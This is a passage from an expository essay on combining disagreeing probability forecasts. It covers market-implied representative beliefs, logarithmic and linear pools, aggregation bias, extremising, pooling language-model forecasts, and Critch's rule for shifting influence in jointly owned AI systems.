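If we average this over the members, their consumption averages to the resources per person, leaving the average of their log probabilities. The effective belief is therefore a logarithmic pool, which gives about 0.567 for Ruth and Carl. Norman (2025), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, credits this case to the economist Robert Wilson, who published it in 1968. A member's wealth affects only the constant, which is the same in every state and drops out when we rescale, so the result would still be about 0.567 if Carl were ten times as rich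 as Ruth.

This calculation gives the representative the average resources per person. Suppose instead that it owns the total, which a flood would reduce from 200 units to 160, and is still as cautious as each member, with $a = 0.01$. It would then lose 40 units in a flood, whereas Ruth and Carl would each lose 20. To be content with the same prices, it must think a flood less likely, so its effective belief falls to about 0.52. The prices therefore determine a belief only after we have decided how cautious the representative is.

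The logarithmic pool can also differ from a probability that every member shares. Suppose Ruth and Carl both give "no flood" a probability of 0.5, but Ruth gives a spring flood 0.49 and an autumn flood 0.01, while Carl reverses those two figures. The pool's probability of no flood is then about 0.78. In the market, each sells cheap cover for the season in which they think a flood is almost impossible, so cover for both seasons costs only about 0.22, although both give a flood a probability of 0.5. More generally, Gollier notes that the representative's probability for a state can lie outside the range of the members' own.

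The remaining standard case is constant relative risk aversion, as in the earlier example of the shared reward. Marginal utility is $c^{-g}$, where $g$ measures caution, and logarithmic utility is the case $g = 1$. Solving the trading condition for consumption gives

$$c_i(s) = \left(\frac{w_i\,p_i(s)}{q_s}\right)^{1/g},$$

where $w_i = 1/\lambda_i$ is the member's Pareto weight, as in Negishi's planner. Adding up the members' consumption and substituting into the representative's condition gives

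$$P(s) \propto \left[\sum_i \left(w_i\,p_i(s)\right)^{1/g}\right]^{g}.$$

For Ruth and Carl, with equal Pareto weights and $g = 2$, the term for a flood is $(\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.3})^2 \approx 2.080$, and the term for no flood is $(\sqrt{0.2} + \sqrt{0.7})^2 \approx 1.648$. The effective belief is therefore

$$P(\text{flood}) = \frac{2.080}{3.728} \approx 0.558.$$

This lies between the linear and the logarithmic pool. With equal weights, the formula approaches the logarithmic pool as $g$ grows.

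### Who counts for more

The three answers for Ruth and Carl are close together, so the choice of utility function matters little in this example. The weights matter much more. With logarithmic utility and nine times as much wealth for Ruth as for Carl, the effective belief is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75.$$

If Carl is richer, the representative's probability of a flood is 0.35. So whether the representative expects a flood can depend on who has more money, even when the two opinions stay the same. The derivation doesn't depend on whether Ruth knows more about rivers than Carl.

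Pareto weights and wealth shares are the same only under logarithmic utility. With $g = 2$, Pareto weights of nine to one make Ruth only about 3.2 times as rich as Carl, and the effective belief is about 0.69.

Zimper concludes that individual errors need not cancel out in a market, even though some economists hope they will. Suppose the true probability is 0.55, and Ruth's estimate is too high by as much as Carl's is too low. The simple average of their estimates is exactly right, but the market's probability is wrong if Ruth has most of the wealth. In a large town where wealth is widely spread and unrelated to opinion, the errors could still nearly cancel. They wouldn't if the rich tended to err in the same direction, as they might if the expensive houses were on the waterfront and their owners worried less about floods.

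Wealth also depends on prices. Suppose Ruth repairs flood damage and owns all 200 units available after a flood, while Carl runs a beach café and owns all 200 available without one. A high flood price makes Ruth richer, which gives her belief more weight and raises the price further. With logarithmic utility, the effective belief settles at 0.6. If they swap businesses, it settles at about 0.53, even though their beliefs and the total resources are the same.

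The group's beliefs also depend on how cautious each member is. Gollier measures a person's pessimism by how quickly their probabilities fall, in percentage terms, from worse states to better ones. He proves that the group's pessimism is an average of the members' pessimism, weighted by their *absolute risk tolerance*, the inverse of absolute risk aversion. More tolerant members take on more of the group's risk, so their opinions count for more when the group values that risk. Someone with no tolerance for risk would insure fully and have no influence.

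These weights usually change as the group gets richer. Gollier shows that the effective belief is guaranteed not to depend on wealth only if every member's risk tolerance is linear in consumption, with the same slope for everyone. This resembles Gorman's condition of parallel spending lines, and all three standard cases satisfy it. Suppose instead that Ruth's coefficient $g$ is 1 and Carl's is 2, with equal Pareto weights. If the pair has 2 units in total in each state, its effective belief is about 0.64. At 200 units it is about 0.79, because Ruth's tolerance grows faster than Carl's and she takes on most of the additional risk. Neither of them has changed their mind about floods, though an observer might think the pair had learned something.

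### Aggregation bias

When $g = 2$, the terms for the two states added up to 3.728. If Ruth and Carl had shared a belief, whatever it was, the terms would have added up to exactly 4, so their disagreement multiplied the sum by about 0.93. Economists call this *aggregation bias*. It doesn't arise under logarithmic utility, because a weighted average of probabilities always sums to one.

For a choice between states on a single date, the factor makes no difference, since it multiplies every state equally and disappears when we rescale. It does matter for choices between dates. Suppose that Ruth and Carl are perfectly patient, that they have equal Pareto weights, and that their total resources are the same this year as next year in either state. If they shared a belief, a claim to one unit next year, flood or no flood, would cost one unit today. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3, the price depends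 on $g$:

| Coefficient $g$ | Effective belief in a flood | Price today of a certain unit next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.89 |

This happens because each of them thinks the other is offering favourable bets. Someone with $g$ above 1 mainly feels richer at the prospect of these gains, and so values another unit next year less, while someone with $g$ below 1 mainly wants more wealth to bet with. At $g = 1$ the two effects cancel.

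In *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Jouini and Napp (2007) account for the bias with a discount factor. Their representative has a single belief but values the future differently from the members, and in the classical cases the adjustment is proportional to the dispersion of beliefs. In the example, the adjustment also grows with disagreement. With $g = 2$, the factor is 0.997 for beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.80 for beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1. A system that inferred Ruth and Carl's patience from these prices would therefore conclude that they cared less about next year than either of them does.

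The bias can also appear as a change in the group's resources. In the 2001 working paper *Aggregation of Heterogenous Beliefs and Asset Pricing in Complete Financial Markets*, Calvet, Grandmont and Lemaire look for an imaginary market in which everyone shares one belief. It must have the same prices as the real market, and each member must value an extra unit of wealth as much as they do in the real market. If the members already agree, the method must return their common belief. These conditions determine a single "market probability", but usually only if total resources can grow or shrink by the same factor in every state.

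For Ruth and Carl with $g = 2$, the total has to rise by about 3.6 percent, from 200 units to about 207. They agree in the imaginary market and have no reason to bet, so they need more goods there before another unit matters as little to them as it does in the real market, where both expect to win their bets. Calvet and colleagues show that, if every member's risk tolerance rises with wealth at the same constant rate, the total has to grow when that rate is below one and shrink when it is above one.

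Zimper argues that these constructions differ mostly in interpretation. In a model where people consume only at the end, rescaling the terms gives a representative with an ordinary belief and the same preferences. But in the two-year example, rescaling would wrongly change the price of a guaranteed unit next year from 0.93 to 1.

Economists became interested in the bias partly because shares have historically outperformed safe assets by more than standard models with a single belief can easily explain. In one of Gollier's simulations, disagreement about the chance of a boom quadruples the extra return on shares, while disagreement about the chance of a crash reduces it. Someone who fitted a representative with one ordinary belief to prices in such a market could therefore mistake disagreement among investors for caution.

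### A representative without a single probability

Norman removes the bias by changing how the representative handles uncertainty. His representative is *ambiguity averse*, meaning it dislikes gambles whose odds it isn't sure of. It uses a *capacity* instead of a probability. A capacity assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never assigns less to a broader event than to a narrower one it contains. Unlike probabilities, its values for "flood" and "no flood" don't have to sum to one, so it could assign 0.5 to a flood and 0.4 to no flood, with the remaining 0.1 assigned to neither.

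Norman uses *convex* capacities, which satisfy

$$\nu(A \cup B) + \nu(A \cap B) \ge \nu(A) + \nu(B)$$

for all events $A$ and $B$. Someone with such a capacity considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least its capacity, and judges a plan by its lowest expected utility among them. In the flood example, that means considering every flood probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and assuming whichever is worst for the plan in question.

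In Norman's worked example, two people have the utility function $\sqrt{c}$. One owns a unit of goods in the "low" state and believes the "high" state has probability 0.5. The other owns a unit in the high state and believes that state has probability 0.75. After they trade, the prices imply a probability of about 0.659 for the high state. But if both held that belief and still placed the same value on an additional unit, they would consume only about 0.94 of the unit available. Calvet and colleagues would reduce the total to match that consumption, while Jouini and Napp would raise the discount factor above one.

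Norman changes neither. He considers the capacities that reproduce the prices and amounts traded and are consistent with how each member values another claim, and he chooses the one closest to an ordinary probability, which he calls the *consensus capacity*. Here it assigns about 0.321 to the low state and 0.649 to the high state, leaving about 0.03 unassigned. A representative with the same wealth in both states would pay up to 0.649 for a small claim on the high state but would not sell one for less than 0.679. At any price in between, it would neither buy nor sell, so it can match the market without any change in its resources.

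Both members' probabilities, 0.5 and 0.75, lie outside the representative's range of 0.649 to 0.679, so the range does not describe the spread of their opinions. The representative's caution comes entirely from combining two people who each hold an exact probability. It is therefore quite different from the uncertainty of the governments in Danan and colleagues' paper, whose own estimates were ranges.

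Norman proves that there is exactly one convex consensus capacity if total resources are the same in every state, but a town that might flood would have fewer resources if it did. To cover such cases, he adds an earlier stage in which people can invest in something that pays off only in the poorer state. If the people in this model economy are averse enough to ambiguity, they invest until total resources are equal in both states, and the original argument then applies. The town's real residents may not have invested this way, so the representative may reproduce their prices but hold different total resources.

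### Markets among software agents

Most of this work starts with a market and looks for a belief that fits it. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 1997) instead starts with a group that needs a forecast and proposes setting up a market to produce one. The group would consist of software agents that represent different interests and gather their own information. A central authority may be unable to collect everything these agents know or make them report it honestly. An ordinary pooling rule assumes honest reports, but in a market, an agent that misstates its belief makes worse bets and can expect to lose by it. Agents also have a reason to take part and to gather information worth more than it costs. The operator doesn't have to pay for forecasts, because the agents pay one another.

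In Pennock and Wellman's main case, each agent has constant absolute risk aversion with coefficient $a_i$, and they trade one contract that pays a dollar if an event occurs. At price $p$, an agent with probability $p_i$ buys

$$x_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)$$

contracts, where a negative number means that it sells. If Ruth and Carl both have a coefficient of 0.01, then at a price of 0.567 Ruth wants to buy about 112 contracts and Carl wants to sell the same number. The price at which purchases equal sales is the logarithmic pool, with weights proportional to $1/a_i$. Pennock and Wellman also show that the group trades exactly like a single "super-agent" whose belief is this price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances. The group is therefore bolder than any of its members.

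They see the weights as an answer to an old complaint against pooling rules. In 1985 the statistician Simon French objected that nobody had defined what it means to give one expert twice the weight of another. In the market, it means that one agent is twice as willing to bear risk. But an agent that is more willing to bear risk is not necessarily more accurate. If Carl is four times as tolerant of risk as Ruth, the price falls from 0.567 to about 0.40, whether or not he has better reasons for his forecast. An agent that is completely certain has even more power. If it thinks a flood is impossible, it will sell any number of flood contracts at any price above zero, so one badly overconfident agent could determine the whole group's forecast.

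Limiting what agents can bet doesn't necessarily help. Pennock and Wellman discuss a 1959 scheme by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, modelled on racetrack betting. Each agent has a fixed budget and tries to maximise its expected winnings. If two agents with equal budgets give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the odds settle at a probability of 0.6. The first agent bets everything on the event, and the second divides its money so that the odds match its belief. The odds would be the same if the first agent's probability were 0.95.

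The argument for honesty also assumes that every agent takes prices as given. That is reasonable in a large market, but in a market of two, Ruth could get a better price by bidding as though she were less worried. Pennock and Wellman give formulas for a single contract and for two contracts on events that can't both happen, and leave more general collections of contracts to later work.

### Good prices and good decisions

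Pennock and Wellman also leave group decisions to later work, since a decision such as choosing a medical treatment requires combining people's utilities as well as their beliefs. The effective belief can help with some decisions. Suppose Ruth and Carl have logarithmic utility and will divide the total available in each state according to fixed Pareto weights. A plan that changes those totals then maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs, exactly when it is best for a representative whose belief is the linear pool. But this result assumes that the Pareto weights and the way they share the goods are already settled.

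The representative can match the market's prices perfectly and still judge that the trades behind them left both members worse off. Before trading, Ruth and Carl each had 100 units for certain. Afterwards, Ruth has 145 or 44 and Carl has 55 or 156, and both are pleased because each expects to win. But at the effective belief of 0.55, Ruth's gamble is worth only as much to her as 85 units for certain, and Carl's is worth about 87 to him, so both are below the 100 they started with.

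The flood wall is an example of the opposite problem, in which the members would reject the representative's choice. If the council applies the market's 0.55 to Ruth's and Carl's original stakes, it builds the wall even though neither of them wants it.

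## Which rule should a designer use to combine members' forecasts?

A market combines Ruth's 0.8 and Carl's 0.3 into one probability through prices, so the result depends on their wealth and caution. A designer who gives the representative an explicit forecast can choose the rule directly. With equal weights, the linear and logarithmic pools give nearly the same figure for Ruth and Carl, so there is little reason to prefer either on that basis. Statisticians have therefore compared the rules by checking whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

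### Merging events and adding evidence

The simplest requirement is unanimity. If all members agree on the probability of every state, the pool should return those probabilities, and both rules do so when the weights sum to one. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines two further requirements. Under the *marginalisation property*, the probability of a broad event should be the same whether the narrower events are merged before or after pooling. Under *external Bayesianity*, the result should be the same whether members update on shared evidence before pooling or the pooled forecast is updated on it afterwards.

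Suppose Ruth splits her 0.8 probability of a flood into 0.6 for a minor flood and 0.2 for a major one, and Carl splits his 0.3 into 0.1 for a minor flood and 0.2 for a major one. A river gauge later gives a reading that is four times as likely if a flood is coming as if one is not. The table shows the pooled probability of a flood. The last two rows treat a flood as a single event.

| Order of steps | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
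|---|---|---|
| Merge the two kinds of flood, then pool | 0.550 | 0.567 |
| Pool, then merge | 0.550 | 0.543 |
| Revise on the gauge reading, then pool | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Pool, then revise | 0.830 | 0.840 |

With the logarithmic pool, merging outcomes before pooling can give a different probability from merging them afterwards, so the result depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. For the same reason, the logarithmic pool can change a probability that every member shares, as it did with the spring and autumn floods. The linear pool always keeps a shared probability.

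A linear pool can give different results depending on whether members update on new evidence before or after pooling their forecasts, so a resident who wanted a lower figure could insist that everyone read the gauge before the council pooled. The logarithmic pool avoids this because new evidence multiplies each member's probability for a state by the same factor $L$. When the weights sum to one, the geometric average of these factors is also $L$, so revising the pool has the same effect as revising each forecast. A pool with this property is called externally Bayesian. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) also gives a converse. If the pooled value for each state depends only on that state and the members' probabilities for it, only a logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one is externally Bayesian.

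*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a result from Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues that no formula can meet both requirements about order, except a rule that always copies the same member. Some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, doubted that these failures matter, because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one person's. That defence is weaker for a representative that will act on its forecast repeatedly, since its decisions could depend on when members met to combine their forecasts.

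There is also a case against the marginalisation property. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and their full opinions also cover whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes that idea seriously, the man should stop listening to that professor about Nixon's address as well. A rule with the marginalisation property can't take this into account, because its answer about the address must be the same as if it had seen only the forecasts about the address.

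Another weakness of the linear pool, which follows from the properties listed in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), is that it can link events that every member considers independent. Suppose Ruth gives both a flood and a dock strike a probability of 0.8, Carl gives each 0.3, and both think the two events are unrelated. With equal weights, the linear pool gives each event a probability of 0.55 and gives both happening 0.365, rather than the roughly 0.30 that independence would imply. The representative would therefore treat a strike as evidence of a flood, which neither member does. The logarithmic pool keeps the events independent.

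External Bayesianity is probably the more useful property for a system that receives a stream of evidence. *LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes using language models to turn several agents' local information into probability distributions, and chooses the logarithmic pool partly because it has this property.

### When averaging is too timid

So far, Ruth and Carl have had the same evidence. Suppose instead that both start with a flood probability of 0.5, then Ruth studies the river records and Carl studies the tide records, and each arrives at 0.8. As with the two coin tosses, either pool returns 0.8, although someone who had seen both sets of records should be more confident.

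The reason is easiest to see with *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, so each person's evidence multiplied the even odds of 1 by 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether a flood is coming, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

For members with a common prior and independent evidence, the general rule is

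$$\text{combined odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_i \frac{\text{odds of member } i}{\text{prior odds}}.$$

The combined forecast depends heavily on the prior. If Ruth and Carl had both started at 0.2 and risen to 0.8, the combined forecast should be about 0.98. If they had both started at 0.9 and fallen to 0.8, each would have found evidence against a flood, so the combined forecast should be 0.64, which is lower than either of theirs.

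*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) explains the difference between this rule and the logarithmic pool by who receives the evidence. External Bayesianity concerns evidence that reaches everyone. For evidence that reaches only one member, Dietrich and List introduced a different requirement, *individualwise Bayesianity*, which leads to multiplying the members' probabilities instead of averaging them. Multiplying is a mistake when the evidence is shared, because it counts the same evidence more than once. If Ruth and Carl had both reached 0.8 by reading the same river records, the combined forecast should stay at 0.8, but multiplying would raise it to 0.94.

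A designer also has reason to weight members unequally when their evidence is independent. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) covers votes on a yes-or-no question with an even prior, where each voter receives an independent signal that is correct with a known probability $q$. A weighted vote is most likely to be right when each voter's weight is proportional to $\ln(q/(1-q))$. With these weights, a voter who is right 80 percent of the time outvotes three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time.

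### Extremising

A designer rarely knows how much of the members' evidence overlaps. One compromise is *extremising*, which pushes the pooled forecast further from 0.5. A common version averages the logarithms of the odds and multiplies the result by a factor $d$ greater than one:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With $d = 1$, this is the logarithmic pool with equal weights. With $d = n$, it is the right answer for $n$ members with independent evidence and an even prior. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites two reasons for extremising from Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014): forecasters may state probabilities too close to the middle of the scale, and each may have only part of the evidence.

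*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested the method on a system that searches the news and combines ten runs of a language model. It measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world events, the plain average of the ten runs scored 0.1140. Extremising with $d = \sqrt{3}$, which Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed, improved the score to 0.1085. Applying the same stretch to the log odds of the arithmetic mean gave 0.1076. Ten runs of one model don't provide ten independent bodies of evidence, so the improvement probably came mainly from correcting forecasts that were too close to 0.5.

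The same correction makes forecasts worse when they are already calibrated. If two members both say 0.8 about many events and 80 percent of those events happen, their average Brier score is 0.16. Extremising with $d = \sqrt{3}$ turns 0.8 into about 0.92 and worsens the score to about 0.17. It also moves any forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 further from the truth. If the members started from a prior of 0.9 and both now say 0.8, extremising raises the forecast above 0.8 when it should fall to 0.64.

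The size of the correction is uncertain too. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, Ville Satopää and colleagues estimated that the best factor for their data lay between about 1.16 and 3.92. If two members both forecast 0.8, factors in that range give a pooled forecast between 0.83 and 0.996. Ruth and Carl have already told each other everything they know, so they have no separate evidence to justify extremising their pooled forecast.

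### Can a pool benefit every member?

A designer might also want every member to gain from joining the group. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when this is possible. They model a neural network as a group of "subagents", each with a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes. A subagent's welfare from an outcome $o$ is its *log score*, $\ln P_i(o)$, because training a language model consists largely of raising the log probability that it gives to real text. The group's distribution $P$ benefits subagent $i$ if the outcomes it produces have a higher average log score, by $i$'s own probabilities, than the outcomes $i$ would produce alone. The gain is

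$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\ln P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\ln P_i(o).$$

A linear pool can never give one member a gain without causing another a loss, however many outcomes there are. The proof rewrites the gain as

$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - D(P\,\|\,P_i),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is, and $D$ measures how far the pool is from the member's belief and is never negative. Averaging different distributions spreads the probability out, so the entropy of the linear pool is higher than the weighted average of the members' entropies. The weighted average of the gains is therefore negative, which means that someone must lose. If all the beliefs are identical, nobody gains or loses.

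With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool also can't help both members if they disagree. A member gains only if the pool gives more probability than the member does to the outcome that member considers more likely. The pool lies between the two beliefs, so it can't do this for both. Ruth loses about 0.32 and Carl loses about 0.23.

With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain from a logarithmic pool. Suppose Ruth gives no flood a probability of 0.9, a spring flood 0.09 and an autumn flood 0.01, while Carl swaps the last two figures. The logarithmic pool gives no flood about 0.94 and each kind of flood about 0.03. The log score of each member's own forecast averages −0.358 under that member's probabilities, −0.318 under the logarithmic pool's and −0.445 under the linear pool's.

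The general proof uses the same kind of example. Every member gives almost all the probability to one shared outcome, a little to a private outcome, and far less to everyone else's private outcomes. The logarithmic pool then concentrates on the shared outcome, which every member considers very likely. The construction uses one more outcome than there are members, and it works for any weights unless one member has all the weight. But Lee and colleagues prove that in some groups, the members can't all gain under any positive weights. And if a member is itself a group, such as an organisation, it can gain while one of its parts loses.

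This result is less useful for the town than it sounds. Ruth and Carl both think the chance of a flood is 0.1, but the pool that benefits them puts it at only about 0.06. They gain only in the sense that outcomes drawn from the pool would surprise them less. That is a sensible measure for a language model, whose pooled distribution determines the next word. It also applies to many existing networks, since adding several components' scores before converting them to probabilities amounts to logarithmic pooling. But a flood doesn't depend on what the representative predicts, and Ruth will always expect her own forecast to get a better log score on the actual weather than any pool that differs from hers.

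### Pooling the forecasts of language models

A designer who mainly wants accuracy has a reason to use a simple average of the members' forecasts. Whenever members disagree, the simple average has a lower Brier score, or squared error, than the members do on average. The difference equals the variance of their forecasts. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of a flood at 0.8 and Carl puts it at 0.3. If the flood happens, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.49, which average 0.265. The variance of their forecasts is 0.0625, so their pooled forecast of 0.55 has a squared error of 0.2025. The simple average can still be much less accurate than the best member.

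Pooling helps less when everyone makes the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points to a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for this effect. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ forecasters are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. Spiro puts typical correlations between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. But the correlation partly reflects a lack of information, because forecasters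 who know nothing and always say 0.5 have perfectly correlated errors.

Newer models also tend to agree with one another. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 questions and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The study used the same questions to choose the best team and to score the teams, and it reports no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

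Averaging several runs of one model still helps a little. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, which improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.118 to 0.114. Using a "supervisor" model to find disagreements between the runs and search for evidence to settle them improved the score to 0.1125. After a final correction, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of expert human forecasters on the same benchmark.

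Learning the weights from past forecasts can work better than a simple average. Peng and colleagues combined pairs of language models from ForecastBench, in groups that shared more than 1,000 questions, and left out the best model in each group. A linear pool with learned weights matched or beat the excluded model in 28 percent of 1,121 pairs, compared with 6 percent for a simple average. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, but this overstates how well a designer would do, because the best pair was identified after seeing the test results. Pools of up to five models did little better than pairs.

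*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested ways to combine forecasts from 15 models that answered without searching the web. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the simple average of their forecasts scored 0.313 (lower is better), which is worse than always forecasting 0.5. Averaging log odds did even worse because it gives more influence to confident forecasts, many of which were wrong here. A logistic regression trained on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It weighted models more by how independent their errors were than by how accurate they were. The regression beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, despite its better overall score.

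Combining models' forecasts with people's has had mixed results. On 1,610 forecasts for questions from busy prediction markets, *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.126 (lower is better) and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the model, scored 0.106. On an easier set of 76 questions, the model alone scored 0.075, and adding the market price made the score slightly worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared rankings of new business ventures and found that the best single model did better than pools of models, pools of people, and pools of both.

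### Accuracy and fidelity

These studies judge a pooled forecast by how accurately it predicted what later happened. Besides accuracy, a representative can aim for fidelity to its members' views. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) likewise assess pooling rules by the goals they might serve as well as by formal requirements.

The two aims conflict most clearly in Douven's regression, which gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights. When one of these models raised its probability for an event, the combined forecast fell. This makes sense for a model with predictable errors, but if Carl had a negative weight, the representative would worry less about a flood whenever Carl worried more. Peng and colleagues' learned weights don't have to sum to one, so they can violate even unanimity. If the weights summed to 0.9 and two members both forecast 0.8, the pooled forecast would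 be 0.72.

A designer who wants fidelity should therefore use fixed weights that the members accept and avoid extremising. The logarithmic pool is then better if evidence will keep arriving and the members can first agree on a list of states. The linear pool is better if that list may change, or if members want the pool to keep any probability they all assign to a single event. Under either rule, the pooled probability alone can't show whether the town is divided. If accuracy matters more than fidelity and the members have separate evidence, the representative should collect that evidence where it can, and otherwise learn the weights from past forecasts.

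## Should members whose forecasts come true gain influence?

If the representative learns its weights from past forecasts, accurate members gain more say over what it predicts. Efficiency can also require giving them more say over its goals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves this for a machine that serves people with different beliefs. Critch and Russell explained the theorem's implications for contracts and jointly owned AI systems.

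### A plan agreed before the evidence arrives

In Critch's setting, several people build a machine together. Before they switch it on, they agree on a *policy*, which is a plan for what it will do after every possible series of observations. They all know the policy. Like Ruth and Carl, they have shared their beliefs and still disagree.

Suppose Ruth's 0.8 and Carl's 0.3 are now forecasts of a flood this winter. The representative will see whether a flood happens and then decide how to spend next year's budget. An efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated from that member's own beliefs. If we split each expectation according to what the representative might observe, the sum becomes

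$$\sum_o \Big( w_R\,P_R(o)\,E_R[U_R \mid o] \;+\; w_C\,P_C(o)\,E_C[U_C \mid o] \Big),$$

where $P_R(o)$ is the probability Ruth gives to observation $o$, and $E_R[U_R \mid o]$ is the utility she would expect after it.

The representative's action after a flood affects only the flood term, so it can choose the best action for each observation separately. After observing $o$, it acts as though Ruth's weight were $w_R P_R(o)$ and Carl's were $w_C P_C(o)$. If Ruth and Carl start with equal weights, their weights after a flood are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.3, or about 0.73 and 0.27 when rescaled to sum to one. After a winter without a flood, the rescaled weights are about 0.22 and 0.78.

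After a series of observations, each member's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the whole series, given the machine's actions. If the members all have the same beliefs, every weight changes by the same factor, so the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Critch's proof uses an imaginary coin toss. Heads means that the world works as Ruth believes and only her utility counts, and tails means the same for Carl. The chance of heads is Ruth's starting weight, so the best policy for someone who can't see how the coin landed is the one that maximises the weighted sum. As evidence arrives, Bayes' rule makes heads more probable if Ruth's beliefs predicted the evidence better than Carl's did, and the updated probability of heads is Ruth's new weight. Critch calls the coin a fiction because it links a question of fact to a question of whose values are right. He adds that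 someone who compromised between several outlooks in this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

The rule handles the original flood wall problem better than averaging did. Ruth and Carl each expect to lose more with the wall than without it, so no choice of weights makes it worth building.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to find a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or split it in half. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour.

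If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot that applied the same weights whatever colour it saw couldn't carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1-r$. Giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore gives the cake to Alice if $r$ is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3, and splits it if $r$ is between those values. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could let the colour decide. But Bob would never get more than half the cake, so his expected utility couldn't exceed 20. The case of 1/3 is the same with the names reversed.

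Disagreement doesn't always make a bet worthwhile. If Alice were 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, each would expect only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from betting, so both would rather share and get 20. The theorem gives the same answer. If their weights start equal and the cake is red, the weights become 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 18 and splitting scores 20, so they still split the cake. Attitudes to risk matter too. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, they would share even if each were 90 percent sure of their own color, because betting would be worth only 0.9 × 30 = 27.

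### Wealth that follows Bayes' rule

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* treats these shifting weights as payments between members, made in influence instead of money. Bets in money can follow the same formula. In the earlier market with logarithmic utility, Ruth and Carl started with equal wealth, and after a flood they had about 145 and 55 of the 200 units. Their shares, 0.73 and 0.27, match their weights under Critch's rule.

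Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, explain why. A *Kelly bettor* stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets, which is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility. If everyone bets this way, the market's probability $p_m$ for an event is the wealth-weighted linear pool, as before. When the event happens, a bettor with wealth share $w_i$ and probability $p_i$ ends up with

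$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{p_m}, \qquad p_m = \sum_j w_j\,p_j.$$

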